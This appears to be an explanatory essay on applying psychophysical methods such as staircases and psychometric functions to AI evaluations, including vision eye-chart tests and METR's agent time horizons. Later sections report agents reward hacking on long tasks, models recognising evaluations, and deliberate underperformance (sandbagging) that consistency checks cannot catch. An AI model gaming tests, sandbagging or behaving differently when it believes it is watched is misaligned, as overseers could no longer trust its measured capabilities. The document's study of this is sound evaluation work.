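Another classic measurement in psychophysics is the just noticeable difference, the smallest change that a person can reliably detect. *Do You See Me* (2025) includes a similar experiment, in which a model compares two squares that may differ slightly in rotation. The model missed a rotation of 1 degree when the squares were up to 28 pixels wide but detected it when they were about 56 pixels or wider. The threshold for rotation therefore depends on size, which makes this a suitable task for QUEST+.

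*DiffSpot* (2026) tests whether a model can list the differences between two web page screenshots, and varies both what changes and by how much. The amount of change could serve as a difficulty scale. Free-form answers make a lucky guess unlikely, but a model could list differences that don't exist, much as an incautious listener reports tones that weren't played. A staircase would need to include some identical pairs to detect this.

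### Reading the letter E

An eye chart for people who can't read the alphabet uses only the letter E, pointing left, right, up or down. In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026) showed such charts to four AI models through their ordinary chat apps. Each chart had 61 Es in eleven rows. On four charts every E pointed the same way, and on two the directions varied. Including a chart of ordinary letters, there were 920 trials and 50,420 individual readings. The models ran in a "Fast" mode and a slower "Thinking" mode.

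| Model | Accuracy, Fast | Accuracy, Thinking | Most common wrong answer, Fast | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 97.0% | 93.3% | right | 53% |
| Claude | 76.3% | 78.9% | down | 80% |
| Grok | 64.1% | 96.6% | right | 73% |
| Gemini | 43.0% | 64.4% | right | 59% |

Each model gave one wrong direction more often than the other two, whereas random errors would have been split about evenly among the three. In Fast mode, Claude read none of the Es correctly on the chart where they all pointed up, and all of them correctly on the chart where they all pointed down. It scored 98.7% on the charts with mixed directions, which suggests that it could recognise an upward E but misread a whole page of them.

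Size had little to do with these failures. On charts with a single direction, the models gave the same answer for every E on 96 to 100% of charts in Fast mode and 82 to 99% in Thinking mode. When that answer was wrong, it was wrong for the largest letters as well as the smallest. On the upward chart, Claude's success rate in Fast mode was 0% at every size, so there was no size threshold to find.

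The uniform answers also mean that the 61 readings of a chart are not independent trials. Wasif and colleagues give Gemini's Fast accuracy a 95% confidence interval of 41.9 to 44.1%, which assumes that the readings are independent. If each chart is one judgement, the interval should be up to eight times as wide. FrACT shows one ring at a time, and a test of an AI model could do the same by sending each letter in a new conversation.

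The bias toward one direction also affects the guess rate. With four directions, the usual formula sets a minimum success rate of 25%, but Claude scored 0% on the upward chart. A model that always answers "down" when it can't see the letter has a guess rate of 100% for downward letters and 0% for all others. These average to 25% if the program picks each direction at random with equal probability, so the usual guess rate is still correct in that case, but it can be wrong if some directions are more common than others.

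Random directions don't solve the problem with large letters. Suppose a model reads three directions well but always mistakes up for down. Its success rate can't exceed 75%, so a three-down one-up staircase, which targets 79.4%, would drift to the largest letters and stay there. A two-down one-up staircase targets 70.7%, just below that limit, so it would settle, but on letters that are too large. With the slope from the FrACT example, they would be about 1.6 times the size it would settle on if the model could read all four directions.

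Running a separate staircase for each direction would show which directions the model can read and how small the letters can be in each. Showing the model a few large letters in every direction before the test would reveal sooner which directions it can't read.

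## Could a staircase find the task length at which an AI agent starts to fail?

METR, a research nonprofit, already publishes a threshold for AI agents, which are models that use tools and work through a task in many steps. It measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced this measure, called the time horizon. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. METR estimates a 50% time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Agents usually work several times faster than people, so this figure describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent runs.

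METR fits a logistic psychometric function to each agent's results:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the human completion time, h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. Because the curve uses the logarithm of time, doubling a task's length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.69β, whatever the original length. The guess rate and the lapse rate are both zero. The task length for any other success rate p is h(1/p − 1)^(1/β), so the 80% horizon is h(1/4)^(1/β).

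The data come from Time Horizon 1.1, a fixed suite of 228 tasks that METR released in January 2026. The tasks cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they take a person anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent attempts each task six times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

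### What adaptive selection would save

The bR/4 rule needs a slope, and a published pair of horizons is enough to work one out:

β = ln 4 / ln(50% horizon / 80% horizon)

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the horizons below, which come from METR's data file. The last column applies the rule to a range of 16 doublings, from one second to about 18 hours.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Slope per natural-log unit | Slope per doubling | Saving |
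|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 h | 70 min | 0.59 | 0.41 | 1.6 times |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 h | 54 min | 0.75 | 0.52 | 2.1 times |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 h | 3.1 h | 0.80 | 0.56 | 2.2 times |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 h | 90 min | 0.96 | 0.66 | 2.6 times |

These slopes are shallow, so an adaptive test would still need roughly 40 to 60% as many tasks as the fixed battery.

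Opus 4.6's threshold is close to the top of the range, and its success rate is still 44% at 18 hours. Only 56% of the fall from certain success to certain failure therefore lies within the range, which raises the ideal saving from 1.6 times to almost 3 times. An adaptive test would need about 77 tasks of around 12 hours to match 228 evenly spread tasks, but the whole suite has only 31 tasks of 8 hours or more.

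An adaptive program could fill the gap with shorter tasks, because at Opus 4.6's slope, a 3-hour task gives 85% as much information about the threshold as a 12-hour one. For the same reason, choosing tasks carefully adds little information here.

The tasks that an adaptive test would drop first also take the least computing time. The suite includes 66 very short tasks, mostly under a minute, and METR reports in a March 2026 note on its modelling choices that leaving them out changes the horizons by less than 10%. Dropping them removes 29% of the tasks but saves hardly any computing time.

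### Tasks of equal length

A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks could mean that the agent has an even chance on each task, or that it always solves half of them and never solves the rest. METR says the truth is in between. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the task suite used at the time. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had an even chance on every task, six attempts would have given the same result each time on only 3% of tasks.

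*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. When a system attempted the same task repeatedly, all its attempts had the same result in 83% of cases. If the attempts had been independent and followed METR's curve, the figure would have been about 60%.

A staircase can handle this if it draws a new task at random for every trial, because the tasks the agent always completes and the ones it always fails average out. A repeated task can't count as a new trial. With only a few tasks at each length, the staircase would soon have to repeat some, and the level it settled on would then depend on which tasks it happened to have.

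The pattern suggests that making fewer attempts at each task would be an easier way to save runs. Suppose GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on each task in the middle third. Six attempts at one task would then provide about as much information as 1.4 independent trials, and two attempts as much as 1.2. Cutting the attempts from six to two would widen the confidence interval near the threshold by only about 7%, while using a third of the runs. This is a larger saving than any in the table above, and it needs no adaptive program. The extra attempts are still useful for distinguishing unreliable successes from dependable ones.

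Since tasks of equal length differ so much, a horizon also depends on which tasks are in the suite. When METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new mix of tasks and to random noise. Even a few tasks can change a horizon considerably. Without the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because this removes RE-Bench, five machine learning research tasks on which the model did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

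Task length is a poor guide to difficulty for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes humans, and found almost no rise in that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A staircase would move up and down in the flat region without settling, because an agent is hardly less likely to succeed at the longer tasks there.

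An adaptive test could instead use each task's estimated difficulty for AI, as in IRT. This would probably make the slope steeper and the saving larger, because the slope is shallow in large part because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. The results could still be expressed as time horizons, since Nguyen and Fithian's ability estimates, once rescaled, matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. As usual with calibrated items, the drawback is that earlier agents' results are little help in estimating the difficulty of tasks that none of them could do.

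### How long is a 12-hour task?

METR measures a task's length by paying skilled people to attempt it and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. Nguyen and Fithian report that each task typically gets about four attempts, and that 29% of the tasks have an expert's estimate instead because nobody produced a valid time. Long tasks are the most affected, as METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more.

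According to METR's analysis, 80% of these expert estimates are within a factor of 4 of the true length, and 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of about 3. An error of this size has a limited effect on a single trial. If a task labelled 12 hours really takes 3, Opus 4.6's chance of success is 70% instead of 50%.

The larger problem is that errors in the length estimates don't cancel at the top of the scale, because the tasks labeled as longest are disproportionately ones whose length somebody overestimated. A staircase for a strong agent would run most of its trials on those tasks, and more trials would not remove the bias.

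METR estimated the effect in two ways. Capping all task lengths at 8 hours lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10 to 15%. METR also added extra noise to the lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, but METR can't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, separates random errors from shared ones. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by only 14%, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting the attempts in which people failed raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, whereas METR's correction lowered them. The rate at which horizons double changed by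 less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much more reliable than any single threshold.

### Too few long tasks

In May 2026, METR added a notice to its page saying that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite. It had just measured an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 17.4 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more.

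Choosing tasks well helps when there are many to choose from, but no selection rule can make up for a shortage of long tasks. Even if METR already knew the slope of Mythos Preview's curve, it would need about 50 tasks near 17 hours, each attempted once by the model, to get a 95% interval of a factor of two either way. Having four people attempt each of those tasks would take around 3,400 hours of skilled work, even if everyone succeeded.

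Adding new tasks does help narrow the uncertainty. In Time Horizon 1.1, METR increased the number of tasks of 8 hours or more from 14 to 31, and the upper end of the uncertainty interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

Tasks were also scarce at shorter lengths. *How to game the METR plot* (2025) points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range in which the best models of 2025 had their thresholds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the one- to two-hour tasks and none of the six two- to four-hour tasks, which were mostly cybersecurity contests. The logistic fit gave a horizon of 59 minutes, even though the model solved most of the one- to two-hour tasks. A staircase would have moved back and forth across the two-hour mark and put the threshold there, but it would have relied on the same six tasks. Either figure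 might reflect a weakness in cybersecurity more than a limit on task length.

METR has since extended the scale with new measurements, published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the new suite includes much longer tasks, and models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The human times in the new suite are mostly estimates. This is understandable, since timing four people on a one-week task takes a month of work, but it makes the labels in the extended range noisier.

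### Scores that change after the test

METR's first scores are often provisional, which is a problem for a staircase. Staff look for reward hacking, in which an agent passes without doing the task properly, and several people review suspicious runs before METR finalizes the scores. According to Metavert, METR found that at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than 8 hours were illegitimate.

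A staircase that used the automatic score would move to a longer task after each of these. The horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depends on how METR counts cheating. It was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. With a fixed battery, it could at least calculate all three from the same runs. A staircase that counted cheating as success would have moved on to tasks far too long to be useful for the other two calculations.

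A staircase would be slow if it had to wait for reviewers after every trial. METR's evaluations take at least one to two weeks, although the runs go in parallel and could in theory finish in about a day. The delay comes largely from restarts, repairs and reviews, which a staircase would have to wait for one after another. Some of the newest tasks have no automatic score. In one described in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models design new AI evaluations and METR's researchers judge how useful those evaluations are.

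### How failures on easy tasks raise the horizon

In its March note, METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that every attempt at a task under 15 minutes counted as a success. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

The cause is that METR's curve has no lapse rate. Agents occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy for them, and the curve can only account for these failures by being shallow. The table shows the two curves, calculated from the published horizons, with the second 80% horizon taken as 2 hours.

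| Task length | Success, real results | Success, short tasks counted as solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 min | 98.0% | 99.7% |
| 15 min | 91% | 96% |
| 2 h | 74% | 80% |
| 5 h 20 min | 62% | 62% |
| 12 h | 50% | 43% |
| 30 h | 37% | 25% |

A maximum-likelihood fit minimizes the sum of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities that the curve gives to the results. A failure on a one-minute task has a probability of 0.3% on the steeper curve, which adds 5.8 to the sum, and 2% on the shallower curve, which adds 3.9. A few such failures are enough to make the shallower curve the better fit.

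Flattening the curve makes it pivot around the region fixed by the other results, here at about 5 hours 20 minutes. The predicted success rate falls for short tasks and rises for long ones, so the curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Many failures on tasks of 30 hours or more would prevent this, but the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours. METR thinks this gap is why the change in the short tasks has a large effect on Opus 4.6, the model closest to the suite's upper limit at the time, and not on the others.

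Psychophysicists would add a lapse rate to the curve. With a lapse rate of 1%, a failure never lowers the log-likelihood by more than 4.6, however easy the task and however steep the curve. METR tried a fixed lapse rate of 0.5%, loosely based on how often people fail trivial tasks. Its published figures imply that this lowers Opus 4.6's horizon only to about 11 hours 15 minutes. A lapse rate fitted to the data might lower it further, but the aim isn't to reach 9 hours, because some of the failures that METR erased were probably genuine.

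Agents' failures on easy tasks may also differ in kind from human lapses. A person who misses an easy trial because they blinked will probably get the next equally easy one right. Repeated attempts by an agent at the same task often agree, so an agent that fails a short task may well fail it every time, because the task is unusually hard for AI or something in it is broken. Including a lapse rate would stop those failures from distorting the fitted curve, but it would wrongly treat them as random.

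### One slope for every model

METR's data support using one slope for all AI agents, as FrACT does for all people. METR compared several kinds of curve by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting the results on that family. The logistic curve with a single slope for all models had the lowest error on both of METR's measures. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with 12 measures, and the shared slope beat separate slopes on 11 of them. The differences between the slopes in the first table therefore seem to be mostly noise.

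The shared slope, again inferred from METR's figures, is about 0.84 per natural-log unit. With this slope, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is about 8 hours 20 minutes instead of 12 hours. Counting the short tasks as solved gives a similar result because both methods keep a model's failures on easy tasks from flattening its own curve.

If the slope is fixed and METR's weighting of task families is ignored, the best-fitting horizon on a given battery depends only on how many attempts succeeded, not on which ones. This explains why *How to game the METR plot* could recover METR's exponential trend from each model's overall accuracy and one constant slope. The post treats this as a reason for suspicion. A METR employee replied that other curves give the same trend, and that it arises because the models' raw scores rise steadily on tasks whose lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale.

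If agents share a slope, a staircase only has to find the threshold. But the assumed slope must be right if most trials are on one side of the threshold. Suppose an agent succeeds on 70% of 3-hour tasks and the suite has nothing much longer. A slope of 0.6 puts its threshold at about 12 hours, and a slope of 0.84 puts it at about 8. When trials fall on both sides, as in FrACT, the errors from a wrong slope largely cancel. They don't cancel at the edge of the suite, so evaluators would still need to run a fixed battery on several models first to establish the slope.

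### What a staircase would miss

The 80% horizon matters more than the 50% horizon to someone who wants to hand over work without checking all of it, but a staircase aimed at 50% wouldn't measure it. A shared slope of 0.84 puts the 80% horizon at about a fifth of the 50% horizon for every agent, but that ratio is assumed rather than measured.

A second staircase could look for the 80% horizon directly. Under Kaernbach's weighted rule, the task length would go up by one step after a success and down by four after a failure, on the logarithmic scale. For Opus 4.6 it would settle at tasks of about 70 minutes, which are cheaper to run and easier to time people on than 12-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is also already measured more precisely than the 50% horizon. The top of Opus 4.6's confidence interval is about 6 times the bottom for the 80% horizon, and about 11 times for the 50% horizon.

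Even that staircase would rarely return to the easiest tasks. It would present them only once or twice on the way up, so failures on them would be unlikely to distort the threshold as they did in Opus 4.6's fit, but the test would also miss those failures. Adding an easy task every sixth trial, as FrACT does, would not reveal them either, because an agent that fails one easy task in 200 will usually pass every easy task in a short test. The 66 shortest tasks in METR's suite, at six attempts each, provide 396 trials, in which such an agent would fail about twice. These tasks cost little and can all run at once, so an evaluator could keep them as a fixed set and use adaptive selection only for the tasks that take hours.

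## Does a language model behave as a stable subject during one test?

A subject is stable during a test if its trials are independent and a single psychometric function P describes them all:

Pr(success on trial i | its level xᵢ and everything that happened earlier) = P(xᵢ)

Randomness in a subject's answers is compatible with both conditions. A stable subject at its 50% threshold fails half the time, occasionally five times in a row, and all the methods described so far allow for that. Even a threshold that varies from trial to trial is harmless if the variation is independent from one trial to the next, because it only makes the curve shallower. Problems arise when good and bad spells last for several trials or when the whole curve shifts.

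### People tire and lose concentration

*Observation of time-dependent psychophysical functions and accounting for threshold drifts* (Doll, Veltink and Buitenweg, 2015) analysed the answers of two people who spent ten minutes reporting whether they felt weak electric pulses on the forearm. A single curve fitted to the first person's answers gave a threshold of 0.56 milliamps. A fit that allowed for change over time showed the threshold rising from 0.09 to 0.95 milliamps during the session.

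The single figure is close to the average, as it also was in simulations with about 240 pulses, but the single curve was far too shallow. When Doll and colleagues tracked the threshold with a moving window of 25 pulses, the slope was almost ten times as steep. The single curve made the person look erratic when they were steadily becoming less sensitive. A FrACT run has fewer than 25 trials, so it is too short to track drift this way, but it also takes under two minutes, which leaves little time for drift.

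Lapses are briefer. *Sit still and pay attention*, a paper on detecting lapses in children with a games console's balance board, gives examples such as forgetting what to judge or not looking at the stimulus, after which the person has to guess. Witton, Talcott and Henning (2017), in *Psychophysical measurements in children*, report that 350 schoolchildren aged 7 to 12 got 19% of very easy trials wrong on average. Trained adults' lapse rates rarely reach 5%.

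To see how this affects a staircase, Witton and colleagues simulated a listener with a true threshold of 10. Each run used the two-down one-up rule, started at three times the threshold and moved in steps of 12%.

| Reversals | Trials on which the listener guesses | Average threshold estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 16.8 |
| 20 | 0% | 14.1 |
| 100 | 0% | 10.6 |
| 20 | 5% | 15.3 |
| 20 | 10% | 16.5 |

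The first three rows show how stopping early worsens the estimate when the staircase starts far from the threshold and takes small steps. The last two show the additional effect of lapses. The staircase settles at the level where the listener succeeds on 70.7% of trials. Guessing lowers the success rate at every easy level, so the staircase settles at an easier one. For this listener's curve, that level should rise by 15% when 10% of trials are guesses, close to the 17% in the simulations.

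Guesses are right half the time, so that listener fails only 5% of easy trials. By the same calculation, a child who fails 19% of them would get a threshold about twice the true one. For a child who fails more than 29.3%, the staircase would end up at the easiest level. Such children are probably not rare, since the failure rate on easy trials had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Two groups of children with equally good hearing can therefore get different thresholds if one group is less attentive.

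### Remedies for an unsteady observer

The simplest remedy for lapses is to mix in very easy "catch trials" that don't affect the level of the next trial. The experimenter can estimate the lapse rate from failures on these trials and include it in the fit. Wichmann and Hill (2001) warn that leaving lapses out can significantly bias the fitted curve, as METR's results for Opus 4.6 illustrate. Witton and colleagues point out that an easy trial among hard ones may catch a child's attention and make lapses look rarer than they are.

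In 1991, Leek, Hanna and Marshall ran two staircases at the same time and estimated the lapse rate by comparing how far the tracks diverged with confidence intervals calculated in advance. A slow drift moves both tracks together, whereas a lapse disturbs only one. According to Witton and colleagues, this method does not require the lapse rate to be constant.

Instability also makes results look more precise than they are. Fründ, Haenel and Wichmann (2011), in *Inference for psychometric functions in the presence of nonstationary behavior*, found in simulations that the usual confidence intervals can be too narrow when the subject is unstable, and that collecting more trials does not fix them. A standard formula from survey sampling helps to explain why. If the results of any two trials in the same spell have a correlation of ρ, then m trials in that spell are worth only

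m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With spells of ten trials and a correlation of 0.1, ten trials are worth 5.3. The correct interval is then 38% wider than the stated one, whether the test has 50 trials or 5,000. Fründ and colleagues offer a simple widening of the intervals that works for almost any number of trials and type of instability.

### A new conversation for every trial

If a language model's weights are fixed and each trial starts a new conversation, the model begins trial 200 in the same state as trial 1. It can't tire or improve with practice, and it has no record of how it did on the previous item. In this respect it can be a steadier subject than any person, as long as the provider doesn't change the model or how it runs during the test.

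Whether a model's answers to different questions are independent depends on how the evaluator runs the test. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure*, call independence between questions a strong assumption for people but state that generative models satisfy it. However, the letters on Wasif and colleagues' eye charts were not independent trials, because the model read a whole chart at once.

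When trials share a conversation, the earlier questions and answers become part of the input for each new trial. Worked examples and feedback can help with later items of the same kind. The longer input can also hurt performance, as it did in Kutomanov's word-replacement task. The probability of success at a given difficulty level then depends on the earlier trials, so there is no longer a single psychometric function to measure.

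An adaptive test gives each model a different history, because the model's own answers determine which items it sees. Like an alert human subject, the model could also take an easier question as a sign that it got the last one wrong. *Adaptive stimulus selection for multi-alternative psychometric functions with lapses* raises a similar concern about people, who may adapt to the particular stimuli that an adaptive procedure shows them. The order of the trials can bias the estimate only if the subject is not stable, because the choice of trials then changes the thing that the experimenter is trying to measure.

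Starting a new conversation for each trial prevents earlier trials from affecting later ones. An evaluator who wants to know how a model performs late in a long conversation can put the same earlier text before every item. The resulting curve will differ from the one measured without that text, but it will be stable. For an agent, a whole task counts as one trial, so the steps within it can share a conversation, but the evaluator has to clear saved files and memories between tasks.

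### Where the randomness comes from

A language model computes a score for every possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities. It can draw a token at random according to those probabilities, or always take the most probable one, which is called greedy decoding. Under greedy decoding, the same input gives the same answer every time, except when small numerical differences between runs on a company's servers change the answer.

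A greedy model therefore passes a particular item either every time or never. The psychometric function gives the share of items at each level that the model passes, and the randomness comes from drawing the items. A staircase works normally if every trial uses a new item. Repeating an item adds nothing, which agrees with the formula above, where m attempts with a correlation of 1 are worth one trial.

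A staircase with only one item per level would give misleading results. Suppose success falls by 0.5 logits per doubling of difficulty, roughly as it does for the agents METR tests, and there is one item at each doubling. A one-up one-down staircase that starts four doublings below the threshold will climb to the first item the model fails, drop back to the one before, pass it again, and alternate between those two for as long as the test runs. The reversals will all fall at the same two levels, yet the estimate will be 1.8 doublings too low on average. Starting four doublings above the threshold will make the estimate too high by the same amount.

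Random sampling can make repeated attempts at an item differ, but METR's repeated runs showed that they tend to agree, so new items are almost always a better use of the budget than repeats. Sampling settings can also shift the curve, so an evaluator should hold them constant and report them with the threshold.

### More than right or wrong

An evaluator with access to a model's scores can see how much higher one answer scored than another, whereas a person's button press shows only which answer they chose. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) studied these score differences in four models that take both images and text. In three of the tasks, the model chose between two answers about the contrast, size or shape of simple figures. Identical images give identical scores, so each level of difficulty had many images that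 differed only in irrelevant details, such as the positions of the figures.

The measure is the difference between the model's scores for the two answers, which equals the log-odds it gives to one over the other. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, the probability of choosing an answer followed an ordinary psychometric function, and the average score difference rose almost linearly with the evidence for that answer. The size of the difference also predicted whether the model was right at a fixed difficulty. In the contrast task, difficulty alone predicted success at 0.864, the score difference at 0.907 and the two together at 0.926, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

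By a rough calculation, on trials where the model is right 75% of the time, the score difference carries about 1.5 times as much information about the 75% threshold as a right-or-wrong mark. The ratio rises to almost 4 at 99% correct and about 15 at 99.9%. The calculation assumes a straight-line relationship, normally distributed scatter from image to image, and no preference for either answer.

The score difference makes easy trials informative because it shows the margin by which the model got them right. An evaluator who can read the scores therefore needs fewer trials and has less reason to place them near the threshold, which removes much of the advantage of adaptive testing.

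The scores can also help explain failures. As the contrast task got easier, Qwen's score difference grew on correct answers and shrank on errors, so its errors on easy images tended to be near misses. An error on an easy item with a large score difference would break this pattern, and the evaluator should check the item and its answer key. In the size task, Qwen was biased against the lower circle, choosing it only about 12.5% of the time when both answers were equally good. An unbiased model would choose it half the time.

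The method suits short answers with a few fixed options. In more complex visual reasoning, Kumaran and colleagues found that the score difference still predicted success, but they did not find the full pattern from the simple tasks. An agent that works for hours has no single pair of scores to compare, and companies don't always let outsiders see the scores.

### The same question in other words

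A printed ring looks the same to everyone who takes an eye test, but an evaluator can put one question to a model in many ways. Jo and Wilson describe the result for question i as

score = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + random error

where θᵢ is the model's average success over all natural wordings of the question, and s(xᵢ) is the amount by which the wording xᵢ raises or lowers it. Over all wordings, s averages zero. A benchmark normally uses only one wording per question, often in a similar style throughout, so the effects need not cancel. No amount of data from that benchmark can separate them from ability, because a higher θ with a lower s would produce the same scores.

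To estimate the effect, Jo and Wilson compared the original wordings with sets of rewordings on eight tasks and seven small open models. In 38 of the 56 combinations of task and model, the original wording gave a systematically different score, by up to 15 percentage points. It raised some models' scores and lowered others', with no visible pattern. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, OpenAI models from 2025, were less affected, but the difference reached 8 points in one case.

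Such a shift matters most when the curve is shallow. With a slope of 0.5 logits per doubling, a wording that reduces the success rate by 8 points near the 50% level lowers the threshold by about 0.6 doublings, and a 15-point reduction more than halves the threshold. With a slope of 2, the same reductions lower it by about 0.2 and 0.3 doublings. A staircase that uses one template throughout will converge on the shifted threshold. The subject is stable during that test, but the curve describes the model and the template together.

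Jo and Wilson's Latent Ability Adaptive Test is meant to average out the effect of a question's wording. It selects questions by Fisher information, as other computerized adaptive tests do, but asks each one in m different wordings and uses the average result as the score.

With 20 wordings per question, the algorithm needed 4% to 27% of the questions to reach standard errors comparable to those from the full set. It ranked the models in broadly the same order as a method that used every question, and often separated them more clearly.

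However, the standard errors are probably too small. The algorithm multiplies a question's information by m, which treats 20 wordings as 20 independent trials, but a model that knows the answer to a question will tend to get most of its wordings right. If the results for different wordings have a correlation of 0.3, 20 wordings give as much information as three independent trials, and the true standard error is 2.6 times the stated one. The method that uses every question avoids this by resampling whole questions, each with all its wordings.

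A program that generates new items can also draw a new wording for each one. The effect of wording then varies from trial to trial, which makes the psychometric curve a little shallower but leaves no bias shared across trials.

### When the model recognises a test

Some models can tell that they are being evaluated. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release. In 96% of runs in one AISI test, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026).

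A model may consider that it is being tested without changing its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses Anthropic's audits of the model's behaviour, which used tools for reading its internal states. In 43% of the transcripts, the auditors linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice that the model made, up from 32 to 36% for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for saying little about the size or direction of the effect. Other evidence suggests that the effect can be small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said that they were being tested.

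A model that recognises every trial as a test can still have a stable psychometric curve if it responds in the same way each time, though that curve may differ from the one in everyday use. The curve becomes distorted if recognition varies with difficulty, for example because the simplest generated items look the most artificial. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure how easily models recognise a given benchmark as an evaluation, and an evaluator could apply it separately to each difficulty level.

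The main worry when measuring a capability threshold is deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging. Suppose a model deliberately fails a fifth of the items it could solve. A one-up one-down staircase would then settle at the difficulty where the model could solve 62.5% of items. The measured threshold would be a quarter of a doubling too low with a slope of 2 logits per doubling, and a full doubling too low with a slope of 0.5, which would place it at tasks half as hard as the model's real limit.

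### A few false errors in a short run

A false error is a failure on an item that the model could have solved, caused by a lapse, awkward wording, a scoring fault or deliberate underperformance. In the earlier example, with a 16-doubling range and a slope of 2, changing one success to a failure in an adaptive run of 16 trials lowers the threshold estimate by 0.125 doublings, half its standard error. The same change in a fixed battery of 1,024 items lowers the estimate by 0.016 doublings. With a slope of 0.5, the drop in the adaptive run grows to 0.5 doublings, but the drop in the battery stays the same.

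The long battery is safer because it has more answers than it needs to match the precision of the 16-trial run. A 128-item battery is only as precise as that run, and its result would also move by 0.125.

A longer test does not protect against false errors that occur at a constant rate, just as it does not protect against wrong answer keys. If the model wrongly fails 2% of the items it could solve and the fitted curve has no lapse rate, the battery's estimate will be 0.16 doublings too low, compared with an average of 0.02 for the adaptive run. But the model's failures on the battery's many easy items reveal the problem, so the evaluator can add a lapse rate to the fit. The short adaptive run does not reveal the problem. About 85% of 16-trial runs would contain no false error, and the rest would be off by 0.125 doublings or more.

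An evaluator can check a model's stability by running two staircases with different items, one starting from the easy end and one from the hard end, and seeing whether they converge on the same threshold. Another check is to add catch trials, which are easy items that a stable subject should get right. These work better on models than on children, because a model that sees each item in a new conversation can't notice that one is easier than the last. If a model fails 20% of easy items, ten catch trials have an 89% chance of producing at least one error, but if it fails 2%, the chance is only 18%.

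Another check, practical only with a machine, is to give the model exactly the same items again, in a new order and with a new conversation for each. Under greedy decoding, nearly all the answers should stay the same. If many differ, something is carrying over between trials or the system has changed. Repeating the items with different wording tests for sensitivity to the prompt.

These checks detect inconsistency, so a model that underperformed in the same way on every run would pass them. Its answers could fit a psychometric function well and still give the wrong threshold. Detecting such a model requires evidence other than its answers, such as its written reasoning or its performance in real use. In December 2025, AISI published an exercise comparing ten methods of detecting deliberate underperformance.

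## What happens to the measurement when the model changes between runs?

Starting a new conversation for every trial stops a model's earlier answers from affecting its later ones, but it doesn't prevent changes on the company's servers. An evaluator who tests a model in March and again in June may have measured two different subjects. The same can happen within a single long test that starts on Monday and ends on Thursday. The change can be in the model's weights, the arithmetic used to run it, the serving system or the test settings.

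### Rounding

Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains how this makes a model's answers vary even under greedy decoding. A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the same question can get different answers at different times.

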